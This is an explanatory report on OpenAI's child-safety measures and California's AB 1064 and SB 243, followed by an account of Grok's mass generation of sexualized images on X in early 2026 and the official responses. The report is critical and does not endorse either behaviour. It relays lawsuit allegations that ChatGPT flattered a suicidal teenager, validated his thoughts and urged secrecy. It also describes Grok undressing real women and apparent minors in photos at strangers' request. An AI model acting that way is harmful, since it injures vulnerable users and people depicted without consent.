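# OpenAI's child-safety message at Davos in January 2026 and the Grok image scandal

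## OpenAI, xAI and child safety before January 2026

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions, writes text and makes images. In January 2026 its Chief Global Affairs Officer, Christopher Lehane, told an Indian news outlet at the World Economic Forum in Davos that child safety was a major priority for the company. That same week, OpenAI was rolling out a system that estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18. Meanwhile, regulators were investigating Grok, a chatbot made by OpenAI's rival xAI, for producing sexualized images of women and children. Both were described as child-safety issues, but they involved different dangers. American officials had been warning both companies since the summer of 2025.

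### The organizations and Lehane

About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in the autumn of 2025, according to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, an article on how chatbot companies were changing their policies. xAI is a younger and smaller company than OpenAI. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 and merged it with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. People can talk to Grok privately or call on it in a public reply on X. xAI was also early to offer adult content, introducing sexually explicit chatbots in July 2025.

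Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit best known for telling parents which films, games and apps suit which ages. It also sponsors and lobbies for legislation. In the autumn of 2025, it was advising OpenAI on one product while fighting OpenAI's trade association over a bill.

Lehane came to technology from politics. Alex Heath's newsletter report for Sources, *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, traces his nickname, "master of disaster", to the Clinton White House, where he specialized in opposition research and crisis management. He later helped Airbnb, the home-rental company, survive regulatory fights. Heath describes him as bringing campaign tactics to the competition between AI companies, and Lehane encouraged the comparison, saying Davos reminded him of a New Hampshire town before a primary, with OpenAI as the front-runner. His background is a good reason to compare his themes with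 what OpenAI did, because it means he chose them with professional care, but it is not evidence that he was insincere about children.

### Three harms under one name

Discussions of AI and child safety can refer to any of three harms. Each affects different victims, so the safeguards differ too. In the table, "age assurance" means any way of establishing a user's age, such as guessing it from account behaviour or checking an identity document.

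| Harm | Who suffers it | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a young user | A minor in conversation with the chatbot, for instance one whom it encourages in self-harm or draws into sexual roleplay | Age assurance and parental controls, which put the minor on a stricter version of the product |
| Someone makes a sexual image of a child | The child in the image, who may never have used the chatbot | Limits on what the image generator will produce and on which photographs people can upload and alter |
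| Someone makes a sexual image of an adult without consent | The adult in the image, who may never have used the chatbot either | The same limits on generation and upload |

Age assurance does little about sexual images, because the person requesting one may well be an adult who would pass any age check, and the girl or woman pictured may have no account to check. Image limits don't help a depressed sixteen-year-old in a long text conversation. There is some overlap, since a parent who switches off image generation on a teenager's account also stops that teenager from using it to make a fake nude of a classmate.

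Image generators need limits on sexual images of both children and adults, but the limits are harder to set for adults. A company can have its generator refuse every sexual image of a child, because consent could never make one acceptable. For adults, consent matters, and software can't determine from a photograph whether the person gave it. The company therefore has to refuse all sexualized edits of real people or accept that some of the images it produces will be abuse.

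Lawmakers and companies separate these problems in laws and policy documents, but tend to blur them in public statements. California's October 2025 package of AI laws dealt with chatbots in one bill and had separate protections against deepfake pornography, as O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) explains. OpenAI published one policy document on teenagers who use AI and a later one, *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation of children.

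### Lawsuits and inquiries, August to November 2025

Nearly all the pressure on OpenAI in the second half of 2025 concerned young users. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of 42 states and two US territories, wrote to the leading AI companies about chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children. Meta's conduct prompted the letter. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had allowed its AI assistants to flirt and play romantic roles with children as young as eight. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists OpenAI and xAI among the letter's thirteen recipients.

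The attorneys general conceded that government had been too slow to deal with social media. "Lesson learned," they wrote (quoted in 404 Media, 2025), and they warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The letter could not compel the companies to act, but its signatories included the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. OpenAI later named both among the officials it had consulted on parental controls.

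The next day Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months treated it as his closest confidant. It also alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, urged him to keep them from his family, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

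Four of the seven claims in the case allege that the product was defective, through faulty design or a failure to warn. The others are an unfair-competition claim, a wrongful-death claim and a survival action, in which the parents sue on their dead son's behalf. The parents blame features of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched in May 2024: a memory that accumulated intimate details, a humanlike manner, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. They allege that Altman rushed the launch and bypassed OpenAI's safety procedures. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

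The parents allege that OpenAI already had the means to cut off dangerous conversations and used them to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use them for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI published a blog post about its safeguards on the day of the filing. It has denied the family's allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*.

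In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Its commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce their age limits, and what they tell parents. It used its 6(b) power, which allows broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The companies had to answer, but the FTC had not accused them of anything. The inquiry's listed topics include children's use of the chatbots but not sexual images of real people.

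Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, again in California state courts. Fortune (2025) reported claims of wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat Google to market. The suits concern seven people. Four died by suicide, and the other three survived what the lawyers describe as delusions and psychological harm that ChatGPT encouraged.

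Most of these suits concern adults, although news coverage often placed them alongside the Raine case. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a press release from one of the two legal organizations behind the suits, lists the ages of all seven people. Amaurie Lacey of Georgia was 17, and the other six were between 23 and 48. A perfectly accurate age check would have left those six on the adult version of ChatGPT. If the allegations are right, the fault lay in how the model treated distressed people in general, and safeguards for minors address only part of that problem.

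### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI did retrain its GPT-5 model to respond better to users of all ages who showed signs of suicidal intent or excessive emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company disclosed that about 0.15 percent of the chatbot's users, some 1.2 million people, showed such signs. *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the share of suicidal conversations in which the model responded as the company wanted rose from 77 to 91 percent.

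OpenAI introduced its measures for teenagers in three steps. On 29 September it launched parental controls, which it had announced early that month, shortly after the Raine suit. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the controls as developed with Common Sense Media. OpenAI itself lists Common Sense Media only as one of several groups it worked with.

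According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or teenager can send the other an invitation to link accounts, which the other has to accept. ChatGPT then automatically cuts back on graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay for the teenager. Only the parent can lift these restrictions. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training.

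OpenAI also uses software to detect signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. A small team of trained people reviews each case and, if it sees acute distress, contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert. OpenAI expected some false alarms but said they were better than not alerting parents. It had not yet decided when it would call the police or emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

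The system works only if a family knows about it and a teenager agrees to it. A teenager can unlink the account at any time, although the parent then gets a notice, and the linking process doesn't detect a second account that the parent doesn't know about. OpenAI also warned that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and that a determined user could get around them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called the controls "a good starting point". OpenAI intended to address the reliance on families opting in through age prediction, a plan it had set out in September, which would apply teen settings automatically.

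The Teen Safety Blueprint, a policy document written for legislators, followed on 6 November, the same day as the seven lawsuits. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described it as an attempt to get ahead of criticism and shape the norms for teenagers' use of AI. At the time, several states were considering AI safety laws and US senators were proposing to ban chatbots for minors. Axios' reading seems right, though it isn't especially damning. A company with working safeguards has good reason to want them written into law, and so does a company that fears stricter rules. The Blueprint alone isn't enough to determine which description fits OpenAI.

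On 18 December OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the principles apply to users aged 13 to 17. Under them, the model should put a teenager's safety before other goals, encourage offline relationships and point to trusted help, be open about what the teenager can expect, and avoid talking down to teenagers or treating them as adults. It should take extra care with self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous substances, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

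OpenAI said the Principles describe "intended model behavior", so they don't show how ChatGPT actually responds. OpenAI can also apply them only to teenagers it can identify. In December, those were teenagers who had given their age at signup or whose parents had linked an account, because age prediction was still in early rollout.

The parental controls and the Principles both protect teenagers who use ChatGPT, but neither restricts what an adult can ask an image generator to make.

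### AB 1064 and SB 243

While OpenAI was changing its product, California's legislature was deciding how much of this to require by law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, her first version would have banned emotionally manipulative chatbots and social scoring for children, required developers to classify their systems by risk, and required written parental consent before a company could train a model on a child's personal information.

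Amendments cut this down to companion chatbots. The bill defined these as systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. According to the staff analysis in California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), that definition took in general-purpose chatbots that behave this way, including the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used. No company could offer such a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct:

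- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging a child to hurt others or break the law, which included making child sexual abuse material
- sexually explicit exchanges with the child
- putting agreement with the child above accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of any of these protections

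The final votes were lopsided, 31–6 in the Senate and 60–8 in the Assembly.

The industry objected largely to the words "foreseeably capable" in the bill. On 19 September the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and two other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. The CCIA (2025) letter argued that almost any chatbot would meet the definition of a companion, that the bill would infringe older teenagers' right to receive information, and that companies would adopt intrusive age checks because some children will foreseeably pose as adults. It also argued that letting private individuals sue would encourage lawyers to stretch the law's wording. Opponents also told legislators that a rule against favouring a child's beliefs over accuracy would cause problems when a seven-year-old asks a chatbot about Santa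 Claus.

The letter's largest figure, a loss of up to $40 billion a year in state tax revenue, is inflated because it assumes that California would forgo nearly all the economic growth that AI might bring. The objection to the legal standard is much stronger. The bill's test was what a chatbot could foreseeably do, so a company's precautions would not have been enough if the chatbot remained capable of the prohibited conduct. OpenAI had just said publicly that its own guardrails could be bypassed. It is hard to see how ChatGPT, if it counted as a companion chatbot, could have met that standard for teenagers in 2025. Bauer-Kahan responded that the bill targeted the most harmful features and left room for educational tools.

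Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reviewed the state's lobbying disclosures for the first half of 2025. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, each reported spending nearly $200,000. CCIA reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, reported $40,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000. All these sums cover other bills too. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on online advertisements about California politics, over two dozen of which attacked AB 1064 by name. The Daily Journal found that Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento over all of 2025 and Meta spent nearly $5 million, and that both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on.

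OpenAI's part is harder to establish. Bauer-Kahan's office headed its press release *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), a reference to a promise that Altman made the day after the veto. In her statement under that headline, however, she blames "the tech industry" for lobbying against the bill and does not single out OpenAI. Lima-Strong's figures have no entry for the company. The strongest link is indirect. Lima-Strong reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are members of TechNet, which signed the veto request and paid for advertisements against the bill. As a member, OpenAI supported an organization that fought AB 1064, but that doesn't show that it asked TechNet to oppose the bill.

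Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October. He called the conduct it targeted "abhorrent" and said he shared its aim, but he thought its broad restrictions might unintentionally ban chatbots for minors. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely, and that they can't do so if the law keeps them away from it. He promised to work with the legislature on a new bill in 2026. His main argument was also the industry's, which is why Bauer-Kahan accused him of siding with "Big Tech". That overlap doesn't settle whether lobbying influenced him, because he could easily have seen the problem with the bill's wording on his own.

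Hours earlier he had signed a narrower bill, SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla. Padilla had written to every member of the legislature in August about Adam Raine's death, according to his office. The bill, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027 they must report each year how often they made such referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

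For minors, the chatbot must also disclose that it is AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Newsom's veto message described this as preventing chatbots from "producing sexually explicit material". This overstates the law, because written sexual roleplay can fall outside both prohibitions.

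These extra duties apply only where the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, and critics told Axios that this made it easy for companies to claim ignorance. AB 1064 would have prevented this by requiring companies, from January 2027, to treat users as children unless they had reasonably determined otherwise. SB 243 also leaves open whether a company "knows" that a user is a minor when its software only estimates the user's age, which is an awkward question for any company building age prediction.

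Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics were early supporters of SB 243, but withdrew their support before it passed because amendments had removed independent audits and added exemptions. The pediatricians warned that the bill could become "an empty gesture". CCIA and the Chamber of Progress came to prefer it to AB 1064, while TechNet continued to oppose both bills. Padilla defended the bill by saying that a law needs a legislature to pass it and a governor to sign it.

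In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" and promised to bring back a stronger bill in 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published Common Sense Media's praise for the parental controls. Before the legislature could take up a new bill, the two organisations were promoting rival ballot measures, which they replaced with a joint one on 9 January 2026.

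## Grok's sexualized images on X, December 2025 to mid-January 2026

In the last days of 2025, many X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. Grok's account posted the results publicly on X. It posted more than four million images in the nine days to 8 January, and estimates of the sexualized share range from about two-fifths to two-thirds.

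### How Grok edited photographs

Grok has its own account on X. Anyone could tag it in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered version publicly in the same thread. According to Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026), a running timeline of the scandal, Musk announced a further editing feature on 24 December. The German broadcaster DW describes it as an "edit image" button. It let users alter pictures on X without the poster's permission or knowledge.

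Most mentions of Grok were in replies to other people's posts. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person replying had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for an image. The rest included ordinary questions, so the 97.5 percent figure also covers many harmless uses.

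The public replies also let targets see the abuse and made it easy for other users to copy. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself and her cat just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini, she told Reuters (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, 2026). She assumed Grok would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating. When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

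Nudification software, which alters a photograph so that a real person appears undressed, had existed for years, but people mostly had to look for it on niche websites or Telegram channels, and it usually took some effort or money. Grok made the same capability free on a large social network. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* contrasts Grok with ChatGPT Images and Google's Nano Banana, which don't publish the images they make. Someone who makes an abusive picture with one of those tools still has to post it somewhere. This difference in distribution doesn't show how reliably the rival tools refuse to make such pictures.

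The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) compares Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Every day, Grok produced several times as many sexualized images as that forum had videos. The comparison is loose, because a video takes more work than a still picture and many of Grok's images were milder.

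xAI had reason to expect this. It had promoted Grok's "spicy mode", which generates explicit content, as a selling point. In August 2025 The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, and other groups wrote to warn of a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, told Reuters they had called the image generator essentially "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

### The surge and the "apology"

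A growing number of users were getting revealing images from Grok by 20 to 22 December, according to an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day cited in Harrison Dupré's timeline. The practice spread rapidly between 28 and 31 December. On the 31st, Musk shared Grok-made pictures of himself in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it.

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December. Conger and colleagues say that interest exploded with Musk's posts, and the timing is consistent with that. But the trend was already growing and the editing feature was only a week old, so nobody can say how much of the surge Musk caused.

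Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and other outlets wrongly reported in headlines that Grok had apologized for one of the images from 28 December, as Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts. A user had asked Grok to write a heartfelt apology for the image. The resulting text expressed deep regret for a sexualized picture of two girls, "estimated ages 12-16", blamed a failure in safeguards and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters later changed its headline.

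Grok wrote the apology at a user's request, and nobody at xAI had issued it. When another user asked for a defiant non-apology, Grok wrote that too, telling critics to log off if they couldn't handle innovation. Because a language model writes text to suit the request, neither text is evidence of what the company thought, and the apology isn't good evidence even for its own details, such as the girls' ages or the review at xAI. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted that xAI had said nothing for days.

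### What X and Musk said

When Reuters asked about sexualized images of children, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", apparently an automatic response. On 2 January Musk posted laughing emojis under AI-edited images of famous people in bikinis.

The tone changed the next day, when Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's Safety account repeated this and said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts behind it and works with the police where necessary. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the statement offered no apology for how Grok worked. X's government-affairs account took the same position on 4 January.

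X had a point about its users, many of whom were publicly asking for potentially criminal images from accounts that police could try to trace. But unlike with pictures that users upload, X's own software made these images and X's own account published them, so the company could have stopped them at the source. X's statement also covered only illegal content. A picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore may be degrading without breaking the law, and in Britain, creating a non-consensual intimate image did not become an offence until 6 February.

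On 5 January Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told reporters that someone had used Grok to undress her in a photograph taken when she was 14. She sued xAI ten days later. On 6 January WIRED counted at least 90 Grok images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. That day Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that engagement over the past four days had been the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and his announcement doesn't show how much of the traffic they attracted.

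### The restrictions of 8 and 14 January

X first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January, and Nolan (2026) quotes an announcement that Grok's account made on the 9th. The change was narrower than announced, because free users could still reach the tools through the Grok tab on X and Grok's separate app and website.

X argued that charging for the feature would make abusers easier to hold accountable. That is plausible, since a payment leaves a record, and the number of images did fall sharply. Charging also meant that X was selling access to a tool that people were using for abuse. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Musk accused the British government of seeking "any excuse for censorship", according to The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says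 it will block Grok from making sexual images*.

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", as quoted in Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026). This denial didn't cover most of the reported images of children, which showed them in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing. WIRED had also reported that Grok's website, which is separate from X, was producing far more graphic material, including images of people who appeared to be children.

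That afternoon, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026), in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests*, reported that Grok had apparently stopped undressing real people for users in the EU and Britain. In the evening X's Safety account announced three rules:

- Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied worldwide and to paying users too.
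- Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through Grok's account.
- Where the law forbids such images, X would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, through either Grok's account or the Grok tab.

The Record found this confusing, since a worldwide ban should make a country-by-country block unnecessary. Most likely, the worldwide rule covered only edits made through the public account, while the local rule also covered the Grok tab and images made from scratch. If so, a user in a country without such a law could still make the pictures through the tab.

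Neither rule covered Grok's separate app and website. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* describes a test on 15 January in which the website still produced an image of Musk in a bikini and then removed the bikini. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published in February, describes a test by nine reporters in which the chatbot still sometimes generated sexualized images of people, even after the reporters warned that those people did not consent.

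X had therefore dealt mainly with the public display of the images. That was worth doing, because the public replies had humiliated people in front of strangers and encouraged imitators. But anyone who made an image privately could still post it or send it to the victim's classmates or colleagues.

### Counting the images

Reuters made one of the first counts on 2 January. It reviewed public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes at midday, US Eastern Time, and found 102 attempts to edit people in photographs into bikinis. Most of the people targeted were young women. Grok fully carried out at least 21 of the requests and partly carried out seven more, or at least 27 percent in total. Reuters did not establish that Grok had refused the other 74, and most of the requests it tallied disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

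The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the posts Grok's account made over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That comes to about 160,000 in a day.

The two best-known estimates, from the New York Times investigation and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), appeared on 22 January. The CCDH is a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The table compares both estimates with the earlier AI Forensics study.

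| | AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 11 days from 29 December |
| Images Grok posted | No estimate | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | Women in images that an AI model judged sexual | Anyone in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids |
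| Result | 53% | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 65%, or 3.0 million |

All three relied on AI models to classify the images. The Times used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual. Judging by the article's links, the second was OpenAI's moderation tool. Reporters then checked a selection by hand.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints the CCDH's table, so readers can follow the arithmetic. The CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images (65 percent) as sexualized. It multiplied that share by the total number of images to get an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualized images. The total must therefore have been about 4.62 million, so each sampled image represents about 231 that Grok posted.

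The CCDH judged that 101 of the sampled images, about 0.5 percent, were sexualized and likely showed children. Multiplying by about 231 to cover the full set gives the published estimate of 23,338. That estimate is imprecise because the count is small. The standard error is roughly the square root of the count, or about 10, so the 95 percent range is about 81 to 121 images in the sample and 18,800 to 27,900 in the full set. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports one sexualized image of a child every 41 seconds, but the same range gives one every 34 to 51 seconds.

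Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate. For a share of 65 percent in a sample of 20,000, the error is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 of the three million images.

Mistakes in classification could matter more, particularly in the count of children. The CCDH had to judge age from appearance, which is hard with older teenagers. If it wrongly counted just 20 of the 20,000 images as showing children, the corrected estimate would be a fifth lower. It could also have missed some children who looked older.

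Bouchaud found a lower rate of such images. In that sample, 2 percent of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this includes fully clothed people. A manual check of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15 percent of the sample. Most images in the sample predate the height of the surge, and Bouchaud does not present the collection as exhaustive, so the lower rate doesn't refute the CCDH's. If either rate held across the full 4.6 million images, there would be thousands of such images.

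The CCDH's overall total is 1.2 million higher than the Times's. The two extra days in the CCDH's period explain little of the difference, because Grok posted only about 200,000 more images in that period. The inclusion of men explains more. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If that also held in January, leaving out everyone else would lower the CCDH's total by more than half a million. The Times's stricter test would then account for roughly another half a million. The CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear, which would include an ordinary beach photograph or Musk's picture of himself in a bikini.

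Neither estimate measures consent. The CCDH did not examine the requests behind the images, so its three million include edits of real photographs, pictures of people who never existed, and pictures that users requested of themselves. Some accounts nevertheless describe all three million as non-consensual, including the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

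The best-supported claim is that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Given how people were using Grok, a large share were probably edits of real women's photographs, but nobody has measured it. Oh's hourly rate, which works out to 160,000 images a day, also supports the general scale. The Times's estimate works out to 200,000 a day and the CCDH's to about 270,000.

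X was slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on the site. Even after X removed a post, anyone could still view the image with its direct URL.

### Government responses up to 20 January

France and India acted first, on 2 January. French ministers reported X to prosecutors and regulators, calling the content "manifestly illegal". India's IT ministry ordered X to remove obscene and unlawful material and report on its actions within 72 hours. The ministry also demanded a review of Grok and threatened X's safe harbour, according to New Kerala's *Musk Warns Grok AI Users Face Legal Consequences for Illegal Content Creation*. Safe harbour is the legal protection that keeps a platform from being liable for what its users post. Losing it in a country as large as India would have been a serious setback for X. Musk's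 warning to users came the following day.

The European Commission called the images unlawful on 5 January. Three days later it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, extending an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). The order made no accusation against X and, as The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* noted, did not open a new investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the risks that large platforms create. The Commission opened one on 26 January.

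Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed on Sunday, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Philippines blocked it soon after. Indonesia called its block temporary and summoned X officials. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, though Indonesia also has strict general rules against obscene material online. The blocks applied only to people in those countries, so someone elsewhere could still use Grok to alter an Indonesian woman's photograph.

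Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine, among other questions, whether X took appropriate steps to keep people in Britain from seeing illegal intimate images and CSAM, removed such material quickly, and used effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. It would also examine whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, a question that applies to the editing tool X had launched on Christmas Eve.

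If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom called X's restrictions of 14 January "a welcome development" and kept the investigation open.

The Act covered the images on X because users could share them. Ofcom (2026) explained in an update on 3 February that the Act mostly doesn't cover images a chatbot makes for one person in private, apart from a requirement to keep pornography away from children. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for the public replies but could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. X's restrictions had not applied to that app either.

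In the United States, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and 28 women's and advocacy groups made a similar request. Neither company had removed the apps by 22 January. On 13 January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. The federal response was milder than those abroad. According to a commentary in Lawfare, some of the fiercest pushback came from Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain rather than from members of Congress who present themselves as defenders of children online.

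California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the letter cited state laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, CSAM and unfair business practices. It covered sexually explicit images of people who had not consented and images of minors in sexual conduct, a narrower category than the "sexualized" images in the CCDH's count. Bonta demanded that xAI stop both creating such material and helping others create it, which treated the company as more than a host for its users' misconduct. He gave xAI five days, until 21 January, to confirm what it was doing. The deadline fell in the week of the Davos meeting.

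## What Christopher Lehane said at Davos and the ballot measure behind it

Lehane spoke to journalists at least twice on Monday 19 January, the first day of the Davos meeting. He gave an interview to Business Today, an Indian business magazine, and appeared on stage at an Axios event. Both times he listed the same four protections for children. He told Business Today that OpenAI was "introducing" them, but at the Axios event he described them as the contents of a California ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had announced ten days earlier. The list mixed ChatGPT features with provisions of the measure, and one item, a ban on companion chatbots for children, went further than the measure did.

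### The interview and the Grok headline

Siddharth Zarabi, Business Today's group editor, and Rajdeep Sardesai, a consulting editor at India Today TV, conducted the interview. The magazine put the video online on 19 January and split the material across several pages. *Why AI Governance Has Become A Global Emergency* (Zarabi, 2026) introduces the full conversation with a list of topics that includes automation, the AI race, misaligned AI behaviour and investment hype, but not children or Grok. A separate video page, *AI Ethics And Regulation* (Business Today, 2026), mentions OpenAI's focus on children, "through age-appropriate models and parental controls", but not Grok.

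Business Today's article on child safety, *WEF Davos 2026* (2026), followed at 10:52 a.m. Indian time on 20 January, when it was still the evening of the 19th in San Francisco. OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction some hours later.

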